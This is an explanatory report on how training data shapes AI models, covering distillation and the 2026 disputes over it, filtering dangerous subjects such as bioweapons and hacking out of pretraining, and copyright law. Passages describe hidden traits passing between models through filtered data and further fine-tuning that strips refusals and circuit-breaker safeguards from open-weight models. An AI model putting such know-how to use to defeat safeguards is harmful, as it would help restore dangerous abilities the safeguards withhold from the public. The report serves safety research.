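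The best-known results come from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It used its reasoning model R1 to generate 800,000 examples, then used them to train six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with two or three passes over the examples. The scores below are from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). LiveCodeBench tests programming, and the other benchmarks cover competition mathematics and difficult science questions.

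| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion parameters | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, practice without a teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
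| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The most useful comparison is with the row for the model that had no teacher. DeepSeek trained that model from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base, using reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. The student of the same size did better on every benchmark, by 25.6 points on AIME. So for a model of this size, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks worked much less well than learning from a strong teacher.

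Distillation was also cheap. DeepSeek estimates that creating its fine-tuning data cost about $10,000 in computing time, compared with $284,000 for training R1 and its experimental predecessor, R1-Zero, from an existing base model. But someone has to train the teacher model first, and DeepSeek thinks that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

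### Manner and ability

Distillation looked much less promising in 2023. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training answers didn't cover well. They learned ChatGPT's confident style but not most of its knowledge, and starting from a better base model helped more than adding training answers.

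DeepSeek's students started from much stronger base models and learned from long worked solutions that include checks and changes of approach. Developers can also discard solutions with wrong answers. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce these students, describes datasets made up mostly of maths and coding problems, each with at least one validated R1 solution.

The 2023 finding still partly holds, because the new students do best on the kinds of problem they were trained on. The smallest one scores three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but 16 points lower on GPQA, where guessing would score 25%. A small model can apparently learn to work through equations more easily than it can store many scientific facts. Distillation may therefore make up for missing maths exercises better than for missing medical texts, at least for small students.

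Researchers have also distilled narrower skills from very few examples. A 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual training examples for a Qwen model, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In a February 2026 paper, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to help train a smaller model to coordinate AI agents on programming problems.

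### Apertus Mini

A developer can distil its own model without breaking anyone's terms. The team behind Apertus, the Swiss model that honours opt-outs, released Apertus Mini on 15 June 2026, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*.

Panferov and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter Apertus over 1.7 trillion tokens and recorded the 256 highest of about 131,000 probabilities at each position. Even compressed, the records took up 1.5 petabytes, roughly 200 times the raw size of the Common Pile. The researchers then trained three student models on them.

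| Base model | Training tokens (trillions) | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus Mini 0.5B | 1.7 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 36 | 52.2 |
| Apertus Mini 1.5B | 1.7 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36 | 57.5 |
| Apertus Mini 4B | 1.7 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 62.1 |
| Apertus 8B, the teacher | 15 | 65.0 |

Each student scores within a point of a similarly sized Qwen3 model that trained on about 21 times as many tokens. According to Panferov and colleagues' figures, training all three students, including computing the teacher's predictions, took about 12% as much computation as training the teacher. Some of this efficiency may come from the text rather than the teacher, because they used the most strictly filtered part of the Apertus corpus. Training a model of the same size on that text without a teacher would separate the two effects.

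Distillation also saves less text than the table suggests. The students needed only 1.7 trillion tokens because their teacher had already trained on 15 trillion, so a developer starting with only a small permitted corpus couldn't get the same result. The students are good at languages, but like their teacher they are weak at mathematics and following instructions.

The training text comes from the Apertus pretraining corpus, which allows copyrighted web pages if the owner hasn't opted out. Panferov and colleagues therefore overstate the permission when they call the text permissively licensed. Apertus Mini was distilled with permission to use the teacher model, but not everyone whose writing was used to train the teacher gave permission.

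### How restricted knowledge reaches the student

If the teacher trained on restricted text, checking the student's training documents isn't enough to show what the student could have learned. In the wizard example, searching those documents for passages from Harry Potter would find nothing, because the information came from the teacher's probabilities.

A teacher model's written answers can pass on much more. Suppose a developer removes every page of a medical publisher's website from a student model's training data, then trains the student on explanations of a thousand diseases written by a teacher that trained on those pages. The student can learn many of the same facts, even though the publisher's wording is gone. Rewriting experiments by Roberts and colleagues suggested that skill in code and mathematics can pass on in a similar way.

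The student learns from what the teacher writes, so knowledge that the teacher never expresses is much less likely to reach it. Researchers have used this to remove abilities. They first apply unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose a subject. The knowledge often remains hidden in the weights, and a little more training brings it back, so they then distill the model into a fresh student. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Lee and colleagues in which such a student could match a model trained only on harmless text.

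There is an exception when the teacher and student start from the same base model. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything that referred to the preference. A student trained on the numbers then named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models.

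This probably happens because two models with the same starting parameters respond to training in similar ways. Learning to copy the teacher's numbers moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, which changes the student's other behaviour too. The researchers also passed on an ability in a toy test. A small image classifier learned to recognise more than half of a set of handwritten digits after copying its teacher's outputs on random noise, although none of those outputs represented a digit.

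This could matter when a company trains a new version of a model on text from another version built on the same base, because filtering that text by topic might not remove everything the teacher model passes on. Claude's abilities are much less likely to reach Qwen this way, because the two have different base models. A company that wants Claude's coding ability has to collect Claude's answers about code.

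### Bans on distillation

According to AsiaOne, OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without permission. These terms are themselves data restrictions, since they keep model-written text out of a competitor's training data even if the competitor is free to use every web page the teacher model was trained on.

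The terms are contracts, though, and distillation itself isn't illegal. A company that buys access to a model has agreed to its terms, but a researcher who downloads answers that someone else posted online may not have agreed to anything. Developers may not know they are using such answers. In the version of its R1 report that appeared in Nature in 2025, DeepSeek said it hadn't intentionally added text from OpenAI's models to the pretraining data, but that some of the web pages it used contained answers from those models.

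A developer who obeys the bans can still distil from an open model. For example, DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence, and anyone with enough hardware can run the model and record its output probabilities. An open model is a good substitute if it already has the wanted ability, but it can't supply an ability that only a closed model has. If an open model learned partly from Claude or GPT, models distilled from it could also gain some of the closed model's ability.

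### The disputes of 2026

American officials suspected DeepSeek of distillation well before 2026. When R1 came out, the White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security.

DeepSeek tested reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B because that model couldn't have seen a reasoning model's answers. Alibaba had released it in August 2024, before OpenAI launched the first reasoning model. After DeepSeek's training, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. This doesn't rule out that DeepSeek used answers from other models when building R1.

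In February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo on distillation to a committee of the US House of Representatives, according to testimony by Mahmood. On 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in breach of its terms. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the requests it describes concerned coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting 28 million responses, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026).

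Anthropic notes that leading companies routinely distil their own models, and it doesn't object to distillation as such. It objects that competitors get abilities this way without paying to develop them, and that the resulting models are unlikely to keep the original safeguards. The worry about safeguards is plausible for a student model trained only on useful coding answers, since those contain few examples of refusing a dangerous request.

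The US government took up the complaint in April, when a White House memo described "industrial-scale" campaigns based mainly in China. According to RTTNews' *Concerns raised over AI model theft campaigns linked to China*, the proposed responses were to share intelligence with AI companies, develop best practices and find ways to hold foreign companies accountable. In July, Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of making distillation the core of their development strategy. The advisory recommends defences but doesn't forbid anything.

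The Chinese government gave the clearest reply. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. A spokesperson said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Alibaba hadn't answered the Global Times's request for comment in June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, calling the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

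### How much the Chinese models owe to it

An American official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the American disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

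The agencies report billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. The reported answers couldn't replace a pretraining corpus, but they could be very valuable in post-training, since DeepSeek greatly changed its student models with only 800,000 examples. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of that number, while the figures for the other three companies are far above it. Counts of exchanges don't show how many answers a company kept or how much its models improved.

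### Whether bans slow anyone

If Anthropic's accusations are right, a ban in the terms of service didn't stop the companies it accuses. Technical safeguards may be more effective. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Reuters report, says that Z.AI planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but missed the date. An unnamed person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Z.AI didn't immediately respond to Reuters. It did release GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, that month, so the safeguards hadn't halted its progress.

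Limits on chips are a separate cause of delay. Since 19 November, a US rule has restricted Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. That forecast concerns computing power, so it isn't evidence about a ban on distillation. The chip rule could also push GLM-5.5 into 2027, which would make it even harder to tell how much of the delay is due to distillation safeguards.

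Distillation can partly make up for a shortage of chips by providing good training examples at little cost. But Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips too, so the chip rule might slow a company's distillation as well as the rest of its training. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes access to chips and access to models for distillation tightening at the same time, so we can't tell from later release dates alone which mattered more.

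Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who wrote the April memo, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But a distilled model keeps the abilities it gained in training. Better detection can only block distillation for later models, which will fall behind only if their developers can't find another model to distill or produce equally good training data themselves.

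ByteDance is a rare example of a company that chose not to distill rivals' models. According to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026), founder Zhang Yiming barred researchers from the practice and accepted slower progress as a result. This suggests that even a voluntary ban can slow a developer down, but there is no published estimate of how much time ByteDance lost. ByteDance also has far more money than Moonshot or Z.AI, so a smaller company that gave up distillation might be slowed more.

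## Removing dangerous subjects from training data

A rule that removes a dangerous subject from training data fails if the model gets the information anyway, from leftover documents, a teacher model or a search tool. In experiments since 2025, filtering has largely kept models from learning some specialist facts, with little harm to their other abilities. It has worked much less well against hacking, which a model can partly learn from ordinary programming.

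### Filtering out a subject

The most thorough public test came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. As a proxy for real weapons knowledge, they tested the models on facts about virology, genetics and laboratory work that are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous ones.

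Their filter has two stages:

1. A program checks each document against a list of terms that are rare outside the subject. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the project, puts the list at about 6,000 terms and the corpus at more than 400 million documents. About nine in ten contain fewer than two of the terms and stay in.
2. A small language model, which the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and deletes those that it scores as too close to the subject.

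Looking up words takes little computation, and the second stage processes only what the first flags, so the whole filter used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

The researchers skipped the second stage for the main corpus of 500 billion tokens and deleted everything the word list flagged. Their two versions of the filter differ only in the last 50 billion tokens of training, which contained more specialist text.

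| Model | Documents removed from main corpus | Documents removed from final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | None |
| Weak filter | 8.42% | 4.96% |
| Strong filter | 8.42% | 9.36% |

In the final stage, the second check cleared almost half of the documents that the word list had flagged, so the strong filter must have deleted a lot of harmless biology. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers repeated a little text in the filtered models' training data so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

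The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions with four options each. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but did not fall as close to guessing. Scores for common sense, reading comprehension and knowledge outside biology showed no overall decline.

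The strong filter removed roughly the same share of text as website opt-outs do, but it removed nearly every page on one subject, while opt-outs remove some of the pages on many subjects.

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried the same idea on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing earns 25%, so the filter removed

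$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 33\%$$

of what the model knew beyond guessing. Scores on prose, code and natural science didn't fall significantly. But the unfiltered model hardly knew the subject in the first place, so this is weak evidence about what filtering would do to a model that knew it well.

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of spotting harmful documents, using artificial examples that a model had written. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written definition of harm, did best. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. The model trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than the one trained on unfiltered text. They suggest this happened because real web pages differ from the artificial examples. A developer therefore can't rely on a filter's test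 scores, and has to train a model on the filtered text to find out whether the filter worked.

### How long the effect lasts

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it a little more so that it stops refusing dangerous questions. If the model never learned the subject, it still can't answer those questions once the refusals are gone.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training their filtered models further on text about the removed subject. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the models still had much less knowledge of it than the unfiltered one. Safeguards added in post-training failed after less than a tenth as much training. Even training on unrelated text quickly undid one of these safeguards, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, but it did not restore the filtered models' knowledge.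 Still, 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the text used in the models' original training, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone with enough money and expertise could restore the knowledge.

Researchers also tried to make filtering more effective by adding false information about the subject to the training text. This often raised the models' scores, perhaps because the false documents made the models more familiar with biology.

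Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using text that someone supplies with the question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstracts. Circuit breaking helped here, so the two safeguards complement each other, although no combination withstood every attack. A company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness by offering everyone a filtered model and giving only vetted researchers a database of the missing material.

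In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues played down the problem of supplied text, arguing that a person who already had the documents would gain little from the model. Kyle O'Brien (2026) has since changed his mind, writing in a forum post that this reasoning suited the chatbots of 2025 but not the agents of 2026, which greatly speed up his own work even though he knows how to program. He still thinks filtering prevents learning, but he calls it insufficient for open-weight models and worries that the 2025 paper "painted a too rosy picture".

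### Removing single tokens

Deleting whole documents wastes harmless text. If a page about growing vegetables contains two sentences on food poisoning, a document filter has to keep or delete the entire page. If it keeps the page, the model can learn from those two sentences, just as GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases quoted in English web pages.

Rathi and Radford therefore removed individual tokens. Their models were too small to know anything dangerous, so they tried to remove medicine and keep biology. They worked in four steps:

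1. They ran sample documents through Gemma 2, a Google model, and applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Many features correspond to a recognisable topic, and the researchers ended up with 600 medical ones.
2. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that all of "insert the catheter" would count and not only the last word.
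3. Labelling a whole corpus this way would have cost too much, so they used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a much smaller classifier. It takes account of the words on both sides, because "virus" means one thing in a hospital report and another in a computer manual.
4. They ran the classifier over FineWeb-Edu and trained models on the result. In one version, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them, much as the Goldfish method used for Apertus skips tokens at random. In the other, a blank placeholder replaces them, so the model never reads them at all.

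For the same damage to medical knowledge, removing tokens did less damage to biology than removing documents. To show how large the effect was, Rathi and Radford calculated a slowdown:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{match}}},$$

where $C_{\text{filtered}}$ is the computation used to train the filtered model and $C_{\text{match}}$ is the amount with which an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally well. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 when they removed documents and more than 7,000 when they replaced tokens.

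These ratios can be converted to model sizes because, at 20 training tokens per parameter, computation grows with the square of a model's size. The document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-filtered model about as well as one with 20 million. The second figure is less certain. The smallest model in the study had 61 million parameters, so the ratio of 7,000 seems to depend on extending a trend line below that size.

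Other tests support the general result. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. In answer to a health question, one filtered model wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but did not affect scores in the other sciences or the humanities.

Some researchers had worried that a model with no training on a subject couldn't learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model, trained without medical tokens, refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a token-filtered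 model only has to detect that the words are unfamiliar.

When the researchers deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by deleting anything remotely suspicious, but this also removes useful text and makes the model somewhat worse at everything.

Another drawback of filtering is that it produces a single model with fixed abilities. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an alternative called GRAM, which the company developed with the research firm AE Studio. The developer adds a separate group of artificial neurons for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, only the virology group changes, and the developer can later delete that group or keep it for trusted users. With four subjects, one training run yields 16 possible models.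 In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering out the subject. Anthropic hasn't used the method in any Claude model it offers to customers.

### Why rare facts are easier to withhold

A filter always misses some documents. Suppose it catches a share $r$ of the documents that state a certain fact, and that $k$ documents state it. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is

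$$P = 1 - r^k.$$

If a filter catches 95% of the documents on a dangerous subject, a fact found in five of them has a 23% chance of remaining in at least one, and a fact found in 100 has a 99% chance. A model may need to read a fact several times to learn it, which also makes the filter more effective against rare facts. Repetition across documents, which limited the losses from opt-outs, therefore makes a subject filter less effective.

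General skills don't depend on any particular set of documents. A model can learn to debug programs from almost any code, and to plan a series of steps from recipes or repair manuals. No list of terms would identify all the text that teaches these skills, and deleting all that text would ruin the model for other uses.

Behavioural tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, are also hard to filter out. In earlier work by other teams, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on scientific facts because they are precise and come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be abusive without precise knowledge.

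Filtering can still work on a large subject. Medicine is enormous, yet Rathi and Radford removed most of it. The subject's size may matter less than whether the model can learn the subject from the text that remains.

### Virus sequences in biological models

Some biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of written language, and a few developers have left out sequences that might help someone design a dangerous virus. The Arc Institute and its partners, who released the DNA model Evo 2 in 2025, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. In their own tests, the model did poorly on those viruses, as intended. EvolutionaryScale also removed some viral sequences from the training data for the open version of its protein model, ESM3.

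Such exclusions may not always last. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a 2026 survey, concludes that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can create a durable safeguard, but filtering out a niche topic doesn't. It cites a 2025 study by Wei and colleagues for the claim about niche topics.

This seems to conflict with the idea that narrow knowledge is easiest to withhold. The likely explanation is that a narrow topic can still be closely related to the remaining training data. Viruses use the same genetic code as the organisms they infect, so a model trained on millions of other genomes has already learned much of what it needs to interpret viral ones. A specific historical fact or laboratory result is not related to the rest of the corpus in this way. O'Brien and colleagues also removed a wide range of text related to their target, including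 harmless biology, which may partly explain why the effect lasted.

### Hacking

The survey lists it as an open question whether filtering can limit hacking without also harming computer defence, which needs much the same knowledge.

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published a rare comparison from a leading model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the company removed security material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general programming material. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model and said it didn't want an open release to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

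According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company found that the model's hacking ability had grown steadily during post-training. It traced the growth to security content in the general training data and security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks, and removed both. It then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software.

| Model | Tasks solved |
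|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open rival | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

(The figures for K3 and DeepSeek come from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.)

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3.1 Pro still gained 47.7 points over its predecessor, compared with the 57.2 it would have gained without the removal, so deleting the security data prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. Most of the rest probably came from better programming skills and the ability to work through long tasks, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

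The test doesn't show what filtering from the start would have done. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so the model kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. A company that removed the subject from pretraining as well might get a larger drop, but it would have to decide what to do with ordinary programming text, which is full of security fixes and warnings about unsafe code.

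GRAM gave a more encouraging result. Cybersecurity was one of its four subjects, and deleting that group removed the knowledge about as well as filtering did. However, the researchers measured how well the model predicted security text, not whether it could break into systems. A model could become bad at predicting articles about hacking and still work out an attack by reading the target's code. Anthropic warns that some abilities may be too mixed up with general knowledge for either GRAM or filtering to separate.

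### Larger models and harmless data

So far, filtering has been more effective in larger models. Rathi and Radford found this for both kinds of filter, and the difference between GRAM models with and without a subject also increased with model size. But the largest of these models had 5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

The trend could reverse, because larger models need to see a fact fewer times to learn it. The few documents that a filter misses may eventually be enough to teach them the subject. Rathi and Radford raise this possibility themselves but suggest that filtering would still help, because a model that had to reason through an unfamiliar subject would give monitoring systems more chances to detect what it was doing. According to the survey, it is unclear whether larger models will need more thorough filtering. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a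 time and then stop working as models improve.

A strong model might also reconstruct a missing subject from harmless text. One reader of O'Brien's posts argued that a model with good general knowledge of physics and chemistry could work out dangerous applications without reading about them, and that only making the model worse at science or reasoning would prevent this. The survey cites experiments in which models combined facts scattered across their training data into conclusions that no single document stated. Those experiments used simple settings, and nobody has shown how strong the effect is with a real filter and a real dangerous subject. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained couldn't reconstruct the missing subject, but they were weak even for their size.

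Leading companies could best settle these questions, but they publish very little. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, according to Fortune (2025). The survey reports that a later study by Wallace and colleagues found the filtering ineffective. Without knowing how much text OpenAI removed, outsiders can't tell whether the filter was too weak or the model too capable. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep quiet about pretraining partly to protect their lead and partly for fear of copyright claims.

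## What follows for laws that regulate AI through training data

Kupferschmid (2026), in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, counts more than 100 copyright lawsuits against AI companies. But copyright is only one reason to regulate training data. Some laws make developers get consent or pay, others make them disclose what they used, and a few are meant to keep harmful material out of models.

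### Consent and payment in Europe

A 2019 European Union copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for "text and data mining", meaning automated analysis that looks for patterns and other information. Copyright owners can opt out, but for material on the web they have to do so in a machine-readable way. Research organisations have a separate exception that owners can't opt out of.

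The directive is older than ChatGPT, and the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025) described a continuing debate over whether the exception covers generative AI at all. The first case on the subject has reached the EU's highest court. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google for using its news articles in the Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, recommended that the judges leave the questions about training unanswered because nothing showed that Google had trained on the articles. He added that the exception generally allows training (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). His opinion doesn't bind the judges, who are still deliberating, and he warns that some of his views on training are provisional (Szpunar, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, 2026).

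Szpunar was stricter about chatbots that retrieve articles to answer questions. He would ask whether the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for instance by evading a paywall, and whether the answer only reports facts or reuses the article's wording so recognisably that nobody needs to read the original. Reuters treated this as a defeat for Google in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot* (2026). If the court agrees, developers could train on most of the web but would have less freedom to use retrieval instead of training.

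The EU's AI Act also requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in Europe, even for free, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting opt-outs. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The EU postponed other parts of the Act this year, but IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53* notes that the copyright and transparency dates did not change.

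Britain has no such exception for companies. Since 2014, its law has allowed text and data mining only for non-commercial research. In December 2024, the government proposed an opt-out system like the EU's. Musicians and authors protested, and the government has since backed away from the plan without replacing it. The 2014 rule therefore still applies, at least to training that takes place in Britain.

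### Whether an opt-out binds anyone

In the EU, a valid opt-out removes the developer's permission to copy, so ignoring it can infringe copyright. It is less clear which opt-outs are valid. A Hamburg appeals court held in December 2025 that a photo agency's notice, written in ordinary prose, hadn't been machine-readable by the standards of 2021. A robots.txt file is a safer choice because developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to obey it, though Meta refused to sign.

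The directive also lets developers keep lawfully made copies for as long as data mining requires. It doesn't make clear whether an opt-out posted in 2025 applies to a copy made in 2015. The Apertus team deleted such copies anyway, but a company that kept them could argue that the directive allowed it.

American law gives robots.txt much less force. In a dispute over a company that scraped LinkedIn profiles, a federal appeals court declined to treat scraping public pages as computer hacking, though it suggested that website owners might sue for breach of contract, copyright infringement or interference with their property. Chang and He argue that a crawler's operator accepts a contract by reading the file and then taking the pages, but they concede that only litigation can settle this. In 2025, a New York judge was not persuaded by the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had broken through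 a technical barrier by ignoring robots.txt, and compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass.

Site owners can also weaken their position by not posting an exclusion. Chang and He read a 2006 case against Google to mean that such an owner has given crawlers an implied licence. That case was about a search engine, which sends readers to the site, so a court might not extend the reasoning to a chatbot that keeps them away.

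### The American cases

US copyright law has no specific exception for data mining, so developers rely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the original.

Two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies in June 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, and that Anthropic could scan paper books it had bought. He did not extend fair use to its library of pirated copies. In Kadrey v. Meta, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta largely because the writers who sued had offered too little evidence that training harmed the market for their books. He thought training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal. He also rejected the suggestion that losing such cases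 would stop AI development. If the books are as valuable as the companies claim, he reasoned, the companies will find a way to pay for them.

Anthropic settled the claim over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026), the company will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors and publishers have claimed about 91% of them. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but can keep its models. The deal sets no precedent, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*.

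The sum is large as a penalty but is a poor measure of what training data is worth. At $3,000 for a book of 100,000 words, a trillion tokens of books would cost about $22.5 billion. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could legally have bought and scanned the same books, and $3,000 would pay for a hundred copies at $30 each. A rule against piracy therefore changes what a developer pays but not what its model can learn, because the developer can buy the same books it would have pirated.

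The most recent ruling went against the developer. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, trained a search engine for lawyers partly on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors at Thomson Reuters write for its Westlaw service. On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that copyright protects the headnotes and that ROSS had not made fair use of them, because it wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

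According to *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the training data came from a contractor that wrote about 25,000 memos for ROSS, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions, graded by how well they answered it. The memo writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions, and the best passages were usually the ones that Westlaw had already linked to those headnotes. ROSS therefore benefited from how Westlaw's editors had matched questions to answers, as well as from the sentences they wrote.

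ROSS already had about ten million court opinions that nobody owns. It could have paid lawyers to write questions from those, which would have cost more but probably trained the search engine about as well. The lower court had concluded that ROSS could have built its product without infringing, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). Good substitutes can hurt a developer in court because they make it harder to argue that the public needed the copying. ROSS had made a broader version of that argument, telling the appeals court that fair use for AI training was "paramount" to national security, as Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reports.

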